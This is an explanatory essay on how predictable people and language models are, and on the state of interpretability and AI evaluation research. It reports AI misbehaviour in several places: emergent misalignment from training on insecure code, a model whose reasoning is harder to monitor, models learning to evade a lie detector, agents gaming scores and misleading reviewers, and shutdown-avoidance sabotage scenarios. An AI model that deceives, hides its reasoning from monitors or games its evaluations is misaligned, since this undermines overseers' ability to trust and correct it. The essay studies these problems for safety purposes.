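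William Ickes studied a more cooperative task, which he calls empathic accuracy. He secretly filmed pairs of people while they waited for an experiment to start. Each person then watched the film, stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. Their partner watched the same film and guessed what they had written at each stop, and judges gave each guess from zero to two points for how closely it matched. Strangers typically earned about 20 per cent of the possible points, and close friends and married couples up to about 35 per cent. Hardly anyone scored above 60 per cent. Because a thought could be about anything, random guesses would score much lower here than on a true-or-false question, so 20 per cent on this task may reflect more insight than 54 per cent at spotting lies.

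Linda Stinson and Ickes found that friends did better than strangers mainly on thoughts about events outside the room, such as a party the week before, which a stranger couldn't have known about. This suggests that their advantage came more from knowledge than from simulation. But Geoff Thomas, Garth Fletcher and Craig Lange found that couples who had been married longer were less accurate, perhaps because they paid less attention.

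### Predicting lives and predicting choices

Detailed records don't make people's lives easy to predict either. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored each outcome on families whose results they had held back:

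R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent (√0.8 is about 0.89). A simple model with four variables, such as the mother's education and the child's earlier grades, did almost as well as the best entries.

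None of the teams met the families, so their predictions tested statistical methods, not folk psychology. They were also predicting events years away, which depend on employers, landlords, illness and luck as well as character. Someone who knows a child well may have a good idea of how she will react to a bad grade but be unable to predict her grades in six years.

People's choices in short experiments are much more predictable. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented a model called Centaur in Nature in 2025. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. A typical experiment might ask people to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Centaur takes a description of the task and a person's earlier choices, and outputs a probability for each possible next choice.

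Centaur is scored with the same penalty that developers use to train language models, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. The penalty is averaged over people's choices, so lower is better. For participants it hadn't seen in training, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.57 and 0.56. A system with no body or childhood therefore predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. But it learned from a great deal of human writing, which may supply some of what people get from being human.

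Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Its predictions of human memory would have been badly wrong on that test. Centaur also may not be good at predicting what a colleague will say at lunch, since that depends on a shared history that no experiment records.

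### Why folk psychology might work on models

Language models learn to predict text written by people, and what people write depends on what they believe and want. A model can better continue a story in which a jealous man finds a letter if it represents what jealous people do. Developers then train the model to present a particular persona, which is usually helpful, polite and honest. A user can therefore predict fairly well that a chatbot will answer a question about a bereavement gently. The user only has to imagine what a kind and well-informed person would write, and doesn't need a theory of neural networks.

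Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a more surprising case in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant never mentioned to the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to some unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. It praised dictators, for example, and said that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

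Folk psychology offers an explanation. A programmer who secretly sabotages a client's work is probably malicious in other ways, whereas one who helps to teach a class isn't. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would write such code. But researchers the team surveyed beforehand didn't expect the result, and an explanation that seems obvious afterwards is much weaker evidence for folk psychology than a prediction made in advance.

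Dennett's approach also predicts the effects of some deliberate changes to a model's internals. An essay in Asterisk describes how researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers to differently worded questions then matched the new location, and it recommended the tower to visitors to Italy, but it still placed other Paris landmarks in Paris. Someone who assumed that the model now "believed" the tower was in Rome would have predicted all of this. The belief may be very unlike a human one, but calling it a belief is useful if it leads to correct predictions.

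### When the character misleads

The character in a conversation can also suggest things about the model that aren't true. Murray Shanahan and colleagues discussed a simple example in Nature in 2023. A chatbot agrees to think of an object while the user asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions. A person who does this has one object in mind throughout. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot may say "a mouse", but if the user generates that last reply again, it may name another small grey object that fits all the earlier answers. There may never have been a particular object, only a character who talked as if there were. (A model that can write private notes before replying could choose an object and keep to it.)

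Shanahan and colleagues therefore suggest describing chatbots as role-playing, which is useful because one model can play many characters. A user who tells a chatbot to act as a ruthless negotiator can predict its next few replies by thinking about ruthless negotiators, but shouldn't conclude much about how it will behave as a tutor tomorrow. People play roles too, but each person has one body, one bank account and one reputation, which make their behaviour more consistent across roles.

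*On the Psychology of a Large Language Model* calls it a category error to describe models with words like "deception" and "intent", and says that researchers who do so project human malice onto a statistical system and overlook how it really fails. The warning is reasonable if "deception" makes people picture a resentful employee. But the word can also be shorthand for a pattern in which the model, when it helps to finish a task, tells users things that its own reasoning contradicts. The label is a good one if it helps us predict what the model does next.

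Folk psychology is least useful when a model makes mistakes that no person would. Karvonen and colleagues collected many of these from ordinary requests. While converting a user's code into MATLAB, a language for numerical work, one model replaced the user's data with a sine wave, apparently because it has a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB. When asked for a light-hearted comedy that included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", a model wrote a story of psychological decline. It wrote a comedy when the researchers changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love". One can see afterwards that "hooked" suggests addiction, but hardly anyone who imagined writing the comedy themselves would have predicted the result.

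Models' abilities are also uneven in ways that people's usually aren't. A person who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so people naturally infer one skill from another. That inference can fail with models. Someone who had just watched Llama explain a theorem would reasonably have expected it to compare 9.8 and 9.11 correctly, yet it had trouble doing so.

### What happened with animals

Scientists who study animals have both overestimated how human animals' minds are and overlooked some of their real abilities. The Asterisk essay recounts how George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, wrote in 1882 of foxes that sought revenge and scorpions that attempted suicide. Clever Hans, a horse, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and his owner apparently sincerely believed that he could. An investigation showed that Hans was responding to the face and posture of whoever asked the question.

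Behaviourists reacted by refusing to discuss animals' mental states. They ran careful experiments, mostly with rats that pressed levers for food, and assumed the results would explain everything else. This made it hard for them to notice more complicated behaviour. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, and many scientists dismissed her as sentimental. Other animals failed tests that didn't suit their bodies. Gibbons ignored tools on the ground because their hands, which are adapted for swinging through trees, are poor at picking things up from a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them.

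Both mistakes are easy to make with language models. Developers train models to please users and to pick up on what they want, so a model can respond to a questioner's cues as Clever Hans did. Janus, the pen name of a couple who spend long hours experimenting with models, warns in the essay that a user's idea of what a model is will influence everything they write to it, and therefore its answers. The therapist's warm manner may have had a similar effect on the chatbots that scored high for anxiety.

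Testers can also underestimate a model. Early models failed word problems that they could solve after a user added "Let's think step by step", which prompted them to write out their reasoning. A researcher who had tested them only without those words would have underestimated them, like the experimenters who left the tools on the ground. Investigators tested Clever Hans by having people ask him questions they didn't know the answers to, and he could no longer answer. Testers can take a similar precaution by not revealing to a model which answer they hope for.

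### How well can people predict a model?

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. They asked people how likely a model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, which is reasonable because a correct answer about Japanese literature is little evidence of ability in physics. When they did, they were consistent enough for software to predict the revisions.

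Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can give its users worse results if they misjudge where it is reliable. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Its user reasonably assumes that it can do all three and gives it equal amounts of each, so a third of its answers are wrong. In their data, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones when the stakes were high, because short interactions made people overconfident. Those models are now old, but the problem depends on how uneven a model's abilities are, not just on how many it has.

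In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, if the first question was whether all birds fly, the follow-up might be whether some do. Participants correctly predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up 61.4 per cent of the time. After reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, they were right 63.4 per cent of the time, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

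With 700 predictions in each condition, the improvement is 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose much more, which resembles the finding that people's confidence doesn't show whether they have spotted a lie. One participant changed a prediction after GPT-4 explained an answer by comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, but that comparison didn't determine GPT-4's next answer.

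Accuracy also varied widely with the type of follow-up question. People were right 82 per cent of the time when the follow-up only changed a word like "all" to "some", even before they read the explanation. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They apparently had the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would respond to such questions.

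### Do explanations and internal readings help other models?

Researchers increasingly use language models to predict what other models will do, because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. Five other models saw one decision and had to predict what the same model would decide in a case that differed in one or two details. They were right 64 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on which model they were predicting, and 70 to 82 per cent of the time when they also saw that model's explanation of its first decision.

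The study measures the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations raised accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent, closing about 36 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the models, that share ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

This is a much better result than Hong and Roth's, but some of the benefit came from correcting a mistake the predictors made without an explanation, which was to expect too often that a small change in the case would change the decision. The explanations roughly halved this error for three of the five predictors. The two strongest predictors improved by only about five points. An explanation from an unrelated model that had made the same decision provided around 90 per cent of the benefit, so most of the benefit probably came from having a sensible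 account of why anyone would decide that way, and only a small part was specific to the model.

Explanations can also make predictions worse. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading one. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and said its principle was not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Anyone relying on its stated principle would have expected it to go straight again. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, and for all the Gemma models they made predictions worse.

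No predictor can be right every time, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations should allow for this. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a predictor who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The remaining gap, from 81 to about 94 per cent, is due to explanations that leave things out and predictors that misuse them.

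Karvonen and colleagues set the harder task of predicting whether an edit to a request would change a model's behaviour. They scored each predictor by the chance that it would rate an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Three leading models scored between 0.79 and 0.82 from the conversation alone. Tools for reading activations didn't help, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.79 to 0.65 when it used descriptions from a natural language autoencoder.

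The individual cases show why. In one, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of one. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. A predictor without the descriptions noticed the default and got it right. In another case, the descriptions corrected a wrong prediction by showing that Gemma had the same association with a piece of code in any context.

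These tools do better with odd habits that researchers deliberately trained into a model, because such a habit often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. When a model misbehaves on an ordinary request, the cause is usually something in the request, which the predictor can already read. The tools may still help find things that aren't visible in the text, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that the conversation is a test, but researchers can't easily check those findings, so it is harder to know how far to trust them.

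### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table shows why these results don't establish that models are more predictable than people, even though 80 per cent is more than 54.

| What someone has to predict | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a stranger is lying (Bond and DePaulo) | 54% right | 50% by guessing |
| A partner's thoughts (Ickes) | 20–35% of points | random guesses score low |
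| A child's grades six years later (Fragile Families) | R² of about 0.2 | 0 for always predicting the average |
| A choice in a psychology experiment (Centaur) | typical probability 0.64 | 0.57 for specialist models |
| GPT-4's next yes or no, by people (Hong and Roth) | 61%, or 63% with explanations | 50% by guessing |
| A model's decision on a similar case, by other models (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*) | 64–75%, or 70–82% with explanations | 50% by guessing |
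| Whether an edit changes a model's behaviour, by other models (Karvonen and colleagues) | 0.79–0.82 | 0.5 by guessing |

The tasks also differ in ways other than scoring. Liars try to hide the answer, while GPT-4 had no reason to hide what it would say about birds. Predicting the families' outcomes meant looking years ahead, rather than seconds ahead to a model's next answer. Karvonen and colleagues also removed cases in which a model's behaviour changed for no clear reason, such as a character's name switching from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. That was sensible for comparing tools, but it makes models look more predictable than they are. Psychologists rarely test whether people can predict that a colleague will say hello in the morning or stop at a red light, so their experiments understate how predictable people are.

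Wrong predictions also differ in their consequences. A teacher who misjudges one pupil can find out and try again, but if a bank misjudges how a model will treat loan applications, every copy of the model may make the same mistake on thousands of applications before anyone notices. Predictions that are right 80 per cent of the time could be good enough for a quiz but far too unreliable for a hospital. An average can also obscure the cases that matter most, such as GPT-4's answers to questions with a reversed assumption.

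To compare people and models properly, researchers could give both the same moral dilemmas, collect a decision and an explanation from each, and ask the same judges to predict what each would decide after the same small change. They would have to pay the human volunteers and stop them from remembering their first answers. Even then, if the judges predicted the people better, it might be because they are human, or just because they have had more practice, having spent their whole lives with people and perhaps a few years with chatbots.

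## Will models become easier or harder to understand as they improve?

People who have learned to predict one chatbot may have to start again with the next. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead on this index, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. If a study of the leading model takes nine months, the lead will typically change five or six times before the study comes out.

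This overstates the problem a little. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Researchers can also keep studying a model after a rival overtakes it, for as long as they like if its weights are public. But most users will have switched to another model, and someone has to check whether each finding still holds for that one.

Unlike AI models, the human brain has hardly changed since people began to study it, so neuroscientists can work slowly and still accumulate knowledge.

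### Reasoning that stays inside

Developers sometimes change the architecture as well as the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers. In an ordinary Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, activations pass through each layer once per token. A looped Transformer runs them through some layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it outputs any text.

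Reusing layers may leave researchers with fewer different parts to study, as shared weights did in image networks. But it may also move reasoning out of readable text and into activations, which people mostly can't read. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for chains of thought.

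Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if someone who reads it can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Gizmodo quotes the company's more detailed safety document, which describes a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile".

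The evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra would try unprompted. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Better behaviour may not make up for worse monitoring. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 20 of every 1,000 tasks and its monitor catches 90 per cent of these cases, flagging 18 and missing two. A newer model misbehaves in only ten, but its monitor catches 70 per cent, flagging seven and missing three. Misbehaviour has halved, but flags have fallen by more than half, so they overstate the improvement, and more cases go unnoticed than before. Whether anything like this happened with Astra depends on how much OpenAI's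 monitor relied on the model's reasoning rather than its actions.

At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) similarly reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Two companies' reports on their own models don't establish a long trend, but such a change makes sense, since people also stop writing down the steps of a sum once they can do it in their heads. Lindsey concludes that developers need better ways to monitor activations directly.

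### Longer jobs and more agents

Models increasingly work as agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked for up to 48 hours. The records of their work were too long for even a monitoring model to read at once, so the researchers had it read them in pieces.

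Rare failures also take more computing to study when jobs are long. If a failure occurs in 1 per cent of two-day runs, researchers need about 1,000 runs, or 2,000 days of computing, to see ten examples. They can run many copies at once, but this still takes far more computing than testing a thousand sentences, which can be done in an afternoon.

Agents that work in groups add a further difficulty. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, from Anthropic, found that teams of agents produced solutions that were more effective than those of single agents but less aligned, meaning further from what people wanted. A researcher who tested only single agents could have missed this. Even copies of one model soon behave differently in a group because they have read different messages. A group of 100 agents also contains 4,950 pairs that could influence each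 other.

### Training against a detector

Like the probe for cats, any detector may stop working if developers train a model against it. Suppose a model lies in 100 of 1,000 conversations and a detector catches 80 of the lies. The developer trains the model with a penalty for every alarm, and the alarms fall to eight. The model might be lying only ten times, with the detector still catching 80 per cent, or it might be lying as often as before, with the detector catching only 8 per cent. Training could produce either result because both reduce the penalty by the same amount.

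To tell them apart, the developer needs a second detector that training never uses, ideally one that works differently, such as by reading activations if the first reads the chain of thought. The developer also can't use the second detector to choose between models. Someone who trains 50 versions and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms may have picked the one that hides its lies best.

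For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from their agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then evaluated the chosen method with a tool they hadn't used to make the choice: Petri, an automated audit that generates new scenarios.

People can also learn to hide what others punish them for. But nobody can adjust every connection in a person's brain until a scanner stops detecting a thought, so neuroscientists have less reason to worry that using their tools will make thoughts harder to detect.

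### Findings that survive a new model

Some findings do carry over between models, such as the induction heads that recur in different language models, but methods carry over more easily. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, the tool that turns activations into lists of words. The original averages over text positions, some of which add mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates the effects separately for each, and largely ignores clusters that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it was better at finding the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning. A demonstration runs on a Qwen model with public weights. Each model still needs its own lens, but the same method can be used to build it.

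In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the start-up Goodfire, made the bolder claim that networks were never as tangled as they looked. One unit in the image network InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had taken as a sign that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and responds in the opposite direction to rounded shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives an estimate of nearly 90 per cent for the much newer Qwen3-32B, counting each unit's positive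 and negative responses separately.

If he is right, GPT-2 XL has become much easier to understand without changing, because the tools for studying it have improved. With 500 units, the margin of error on the 70 per cent is only about four points either way. A bigger uncertainty is how broad a "main meaning" can be. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. "Pointed shapes" is so broad that it could fit many pictures after the fact, so a better test would be to use the phrase to predict which new pictures activate the unit.

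Nanda also doubts that knowing what each unit does would give a complete picture. He suggests that a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a unit for socks. Even counting only pairs, GPT-2 XL's 307,200 units form about 47 billion combinations.

### Networks built to be simpler

Developers could also train networks to be easier to understand. Barez and colleagues list several ways to do this, including weight-sparse training, which forces most weights to zero. In an ordinary layer of 1,000 units, each unit may receive signals from all 1,000 units in the layer before. Tracing the influences on one unit back through three such layers could therefore mean considering a billion routes. If training leaves each unit with only ten inputs, there are at most 1,000 routes.

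Nobody can rebuild a brain this way, so it's an advantage of studying models. But a sparse network may do a job differently from an ordinary one, so understanding it doesn't necessarily explain the models people use. For that, developers would have to deploy the sparse networks themselves, which are likely to cost more to train for the same ability, partly because today's chips are fastest at dense arithmetic. The change Fortune reported in Astra was meant to make the model more efficient. Competing companies will probably keep choosing efficiency unless customers, regulators or an industry standard give them a reason to pay for simpler networks.

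### AI systems as researchers

Models already help to develop their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether they can also speed up the research that keeps those successors safe. The August study by Chen and colleagues is a good but limited test, covering ten alignment failures that benchmarks can already measure, including flattery, deception and unsupported claims.

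For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, and shared their results. Each method got about half an hour on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers disqualified methods that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, combined over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. Because this mean multiplies the scores, a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, compared with 53 per cent under an ordinary average. The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. The best ones also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

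Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20 per cent.

The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from roughly 150 scored methods per failure, while people had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points too high, while the best of four human ideas would score about 2 points too high. This selection effect can't explain a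 difference of 65 points on deception, but the chance to revise might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they conclude that people can choose what to measure and can refine the promising methods that agents find.

### Fixing a failure without explaining it

Most of the agents' methods are useful without explaining why the model behaves as it does, much as aspirin was sold for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98 per cent trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter. This requires knowing which answers flatter, but not why the model gives them. The methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, were a partial exception, because they also edited a pattern of activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusal.

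An explanation matters most when conditions change. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. If researchers knew what caused the flattery, they could predict whether the new training would bring it back. Without that knowledge, they can only test again. They also can't use this approach on a failure nobody has thought to measure.

AI systems may soon produce explanations too, and far more than people can check. Suppose agents write 1,600 explanations and a person checks 50 at random without finding a mistake. The true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent, which would mean more than 90 wrong explanations. This estimate assumes that the mistakes are random, so the spot check offers little protection against a system that misleads people only about things they can't check.

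To trust an explanation, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds. They can ask the AI system to predict the effect of changing the other model's activations or prompt, and then make the change. They can also give it some models with a planted fault and some without, to learn how often it misses a fault or invents one. As a further precaution, Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and another model checked that the paper matched the code.

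Precautions like these are necessary, since Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of them, an agent re-ran an old method hoping for a luckier score, but in a few, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. However, Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code, so the two could have the same blind spots. A reviewer from another company would be safer, and an experiment whose outcome doesn't depend on any model's judgement would be safer still.

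### Is interpretability losing a race?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose a wide range of problems, within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted more people to work on interpretability, companies to disclose their safety practices, and the US to restrict chip exports to China. The restrictions might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to make interpretability more reliable.

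This might not be enough on Amodei's own dates, because a two-year delay from 2027 would end in 2029, and five to ten years from 2025 is 2030 to 2035. He answers that the race isn't all or nothing, because every improvement in the tools helps to find some problems. This is reasonable, but researchers could understand more every year and still fall behind. If they can explain 100 of a model's 1,000 abilities now and 300 of a later model's 10,000, the number they can explain has tripled, but the share has dropped from 10 to 3 per cent. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

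More capable models can also help researchers interpret models, so capability and interpretability are not simply in a race. Cammarata, for example, needed capable AI tools to reinterpret GPT-2 XL. If models become good at research before they become dangerous, they could speed up interpretability. But nobody can rely on that order, and developers can use the same models to build stronger ones.

Amodei also set Anthropic a goal for 2027 that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". Since then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers have given up hope of one technique that would explain everything. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems.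 A year later, Lindsey described a similar change in his team at Anthropic, which used to aim mainly to understand models fully. It now puts more effort into work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model never puts into words.

This doesn't mean Anthropic has given up on the 2027 goal. Detecting a problem requires less than understanding a whole model, so more practical work may bring the goal closer. But nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can say whether the tools find most of them. Researchers can instead plant problems and count how many an investigator finds. Amodei describes an exercise where several teams found a planted fault, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. But Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools work better on planted habits than on the mistakes models make in ordinary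 use. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to meet the goal in 2027, at least if "reliably" detecting problems includes detecting ordinary mistakes.

### Will AI speed up neuroscience too?

AI already does some of neuroscientists' slowest work, such as tracing neurons for brain maps. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

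1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

AI will probably speed up research on models more than research on brains, because it can speed up a larger share of the work. Suppose that analysis takes 60 per cent of a brain study, and that surgery, scanning and waiting for animals to learn take the rest. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the whole study becomes about 2.2 times faster, and even instant analysis would make it only 2.5 times faster. In a study of a language model, perhaps 95 per cent of the work is reading, programming and computing, so the same tenfold improvement would make the study almost seven times faster. These shares are only guesses.

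Research on models could also help neuroscience, and Amodei encourages neuroscientists to study artificial networks partly because they can apply some of the conclusions to brains. But AI may improve predictions about the brain faster than explanations of it. He notes that AI has become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but the patterns it finds are often hard to understand and don't give biological insight. Chirimuuta's examples show that this has already happened with recordings from the brain. A laboratory with an excellent model of the visual cortex may therefore need an interpretability researcher to find out what the model has learned.

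## Who studies AI behaviour and internal states today?

The people who study AI models for a living mostly work for AI developers, non-profit evaluators, government institutes or universities. What they can find out depends heavily on where they work.

### Inside the companies

Jack Lindsey, who ran the experiments on planted thoughts, leads a team called Model Psych within Anthropic's interpretability group. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey (2026) places its work on the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology. His profile at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists the team's subjects as introspection, situational awareness, personas and representations of emotion. Field reported in *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its ‘personality’* that Anthropic was hiring for it early on as an "AI psychiatry" team.

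Lindsey's team also helps audit models before release. Colleagues test a model in scenarios, such as one where it could sabotage a company to avoid being shut down, and the team examines its activations for anything that doesn't show in its answers. Lindsey trained as a computational neuroscientist and left the field partly because it was hard to get good recordings from animals. He says one of the harder parts of his job now is learning enough about computer security to understand what a model has done.

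Members of Anthropic's in-house research teams can examine every weight and activation in Claude, including in versions that the public never uses. But Anthropic pays them, and outsiders can't repeat their experiments on the same model.

### Outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit, measures what AI agents can do and how they misbehave. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which it defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Until recently, such evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally.

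On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, now had "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, has less access and needs permission to publish.

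A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised.

Funding is a problem even for evaluators that refuse fees. METR takes no payment for its assessments of OpenAI but accepts free use of OpenAI's models, and the companies still choose who evaluates them. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for this work. CNBC also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Evaluators need employees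 to feel free to talk to them, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

### Governments and universities

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and funded by taxpayers, so it is less dependent on AI companies for money. It still depends on them for access, because it tests some leading models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

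University researchers can usually query commercial models but not inspect their internals. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot that gave outside researchers information about how people use Claude. Stanford and Oxford each got an analysis of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and METR got one of about 250,000 coding sessions. The researchers saw only aggregated results, not the conversations, and Anthropic paid for the analysis.

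### How many people, and how much money?

Nobody keeps an official count of the people who study AI models' behaviour or internal states, but several hundred is a reasonable guess for 2025. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Many of them don't study models' behaviour or internal states, but the figure also leaves out psychologists who study models without thinking of it as safety work. There are probably more researchers now, since the companies that employ many of them have grown quickly. Lindsey's impression in April 2026 was that Anthropic had become about ten times larger in his two years there.

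Budgets are even harder to add up, because companies rarely say what they spend on this research. In 2025, the UK institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year, but that also pays for work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. METR's largest publicly known grant, in 2024, was about $17 million over several years. Neither figure includes the companies' own research, which may well be the largest part of the total.

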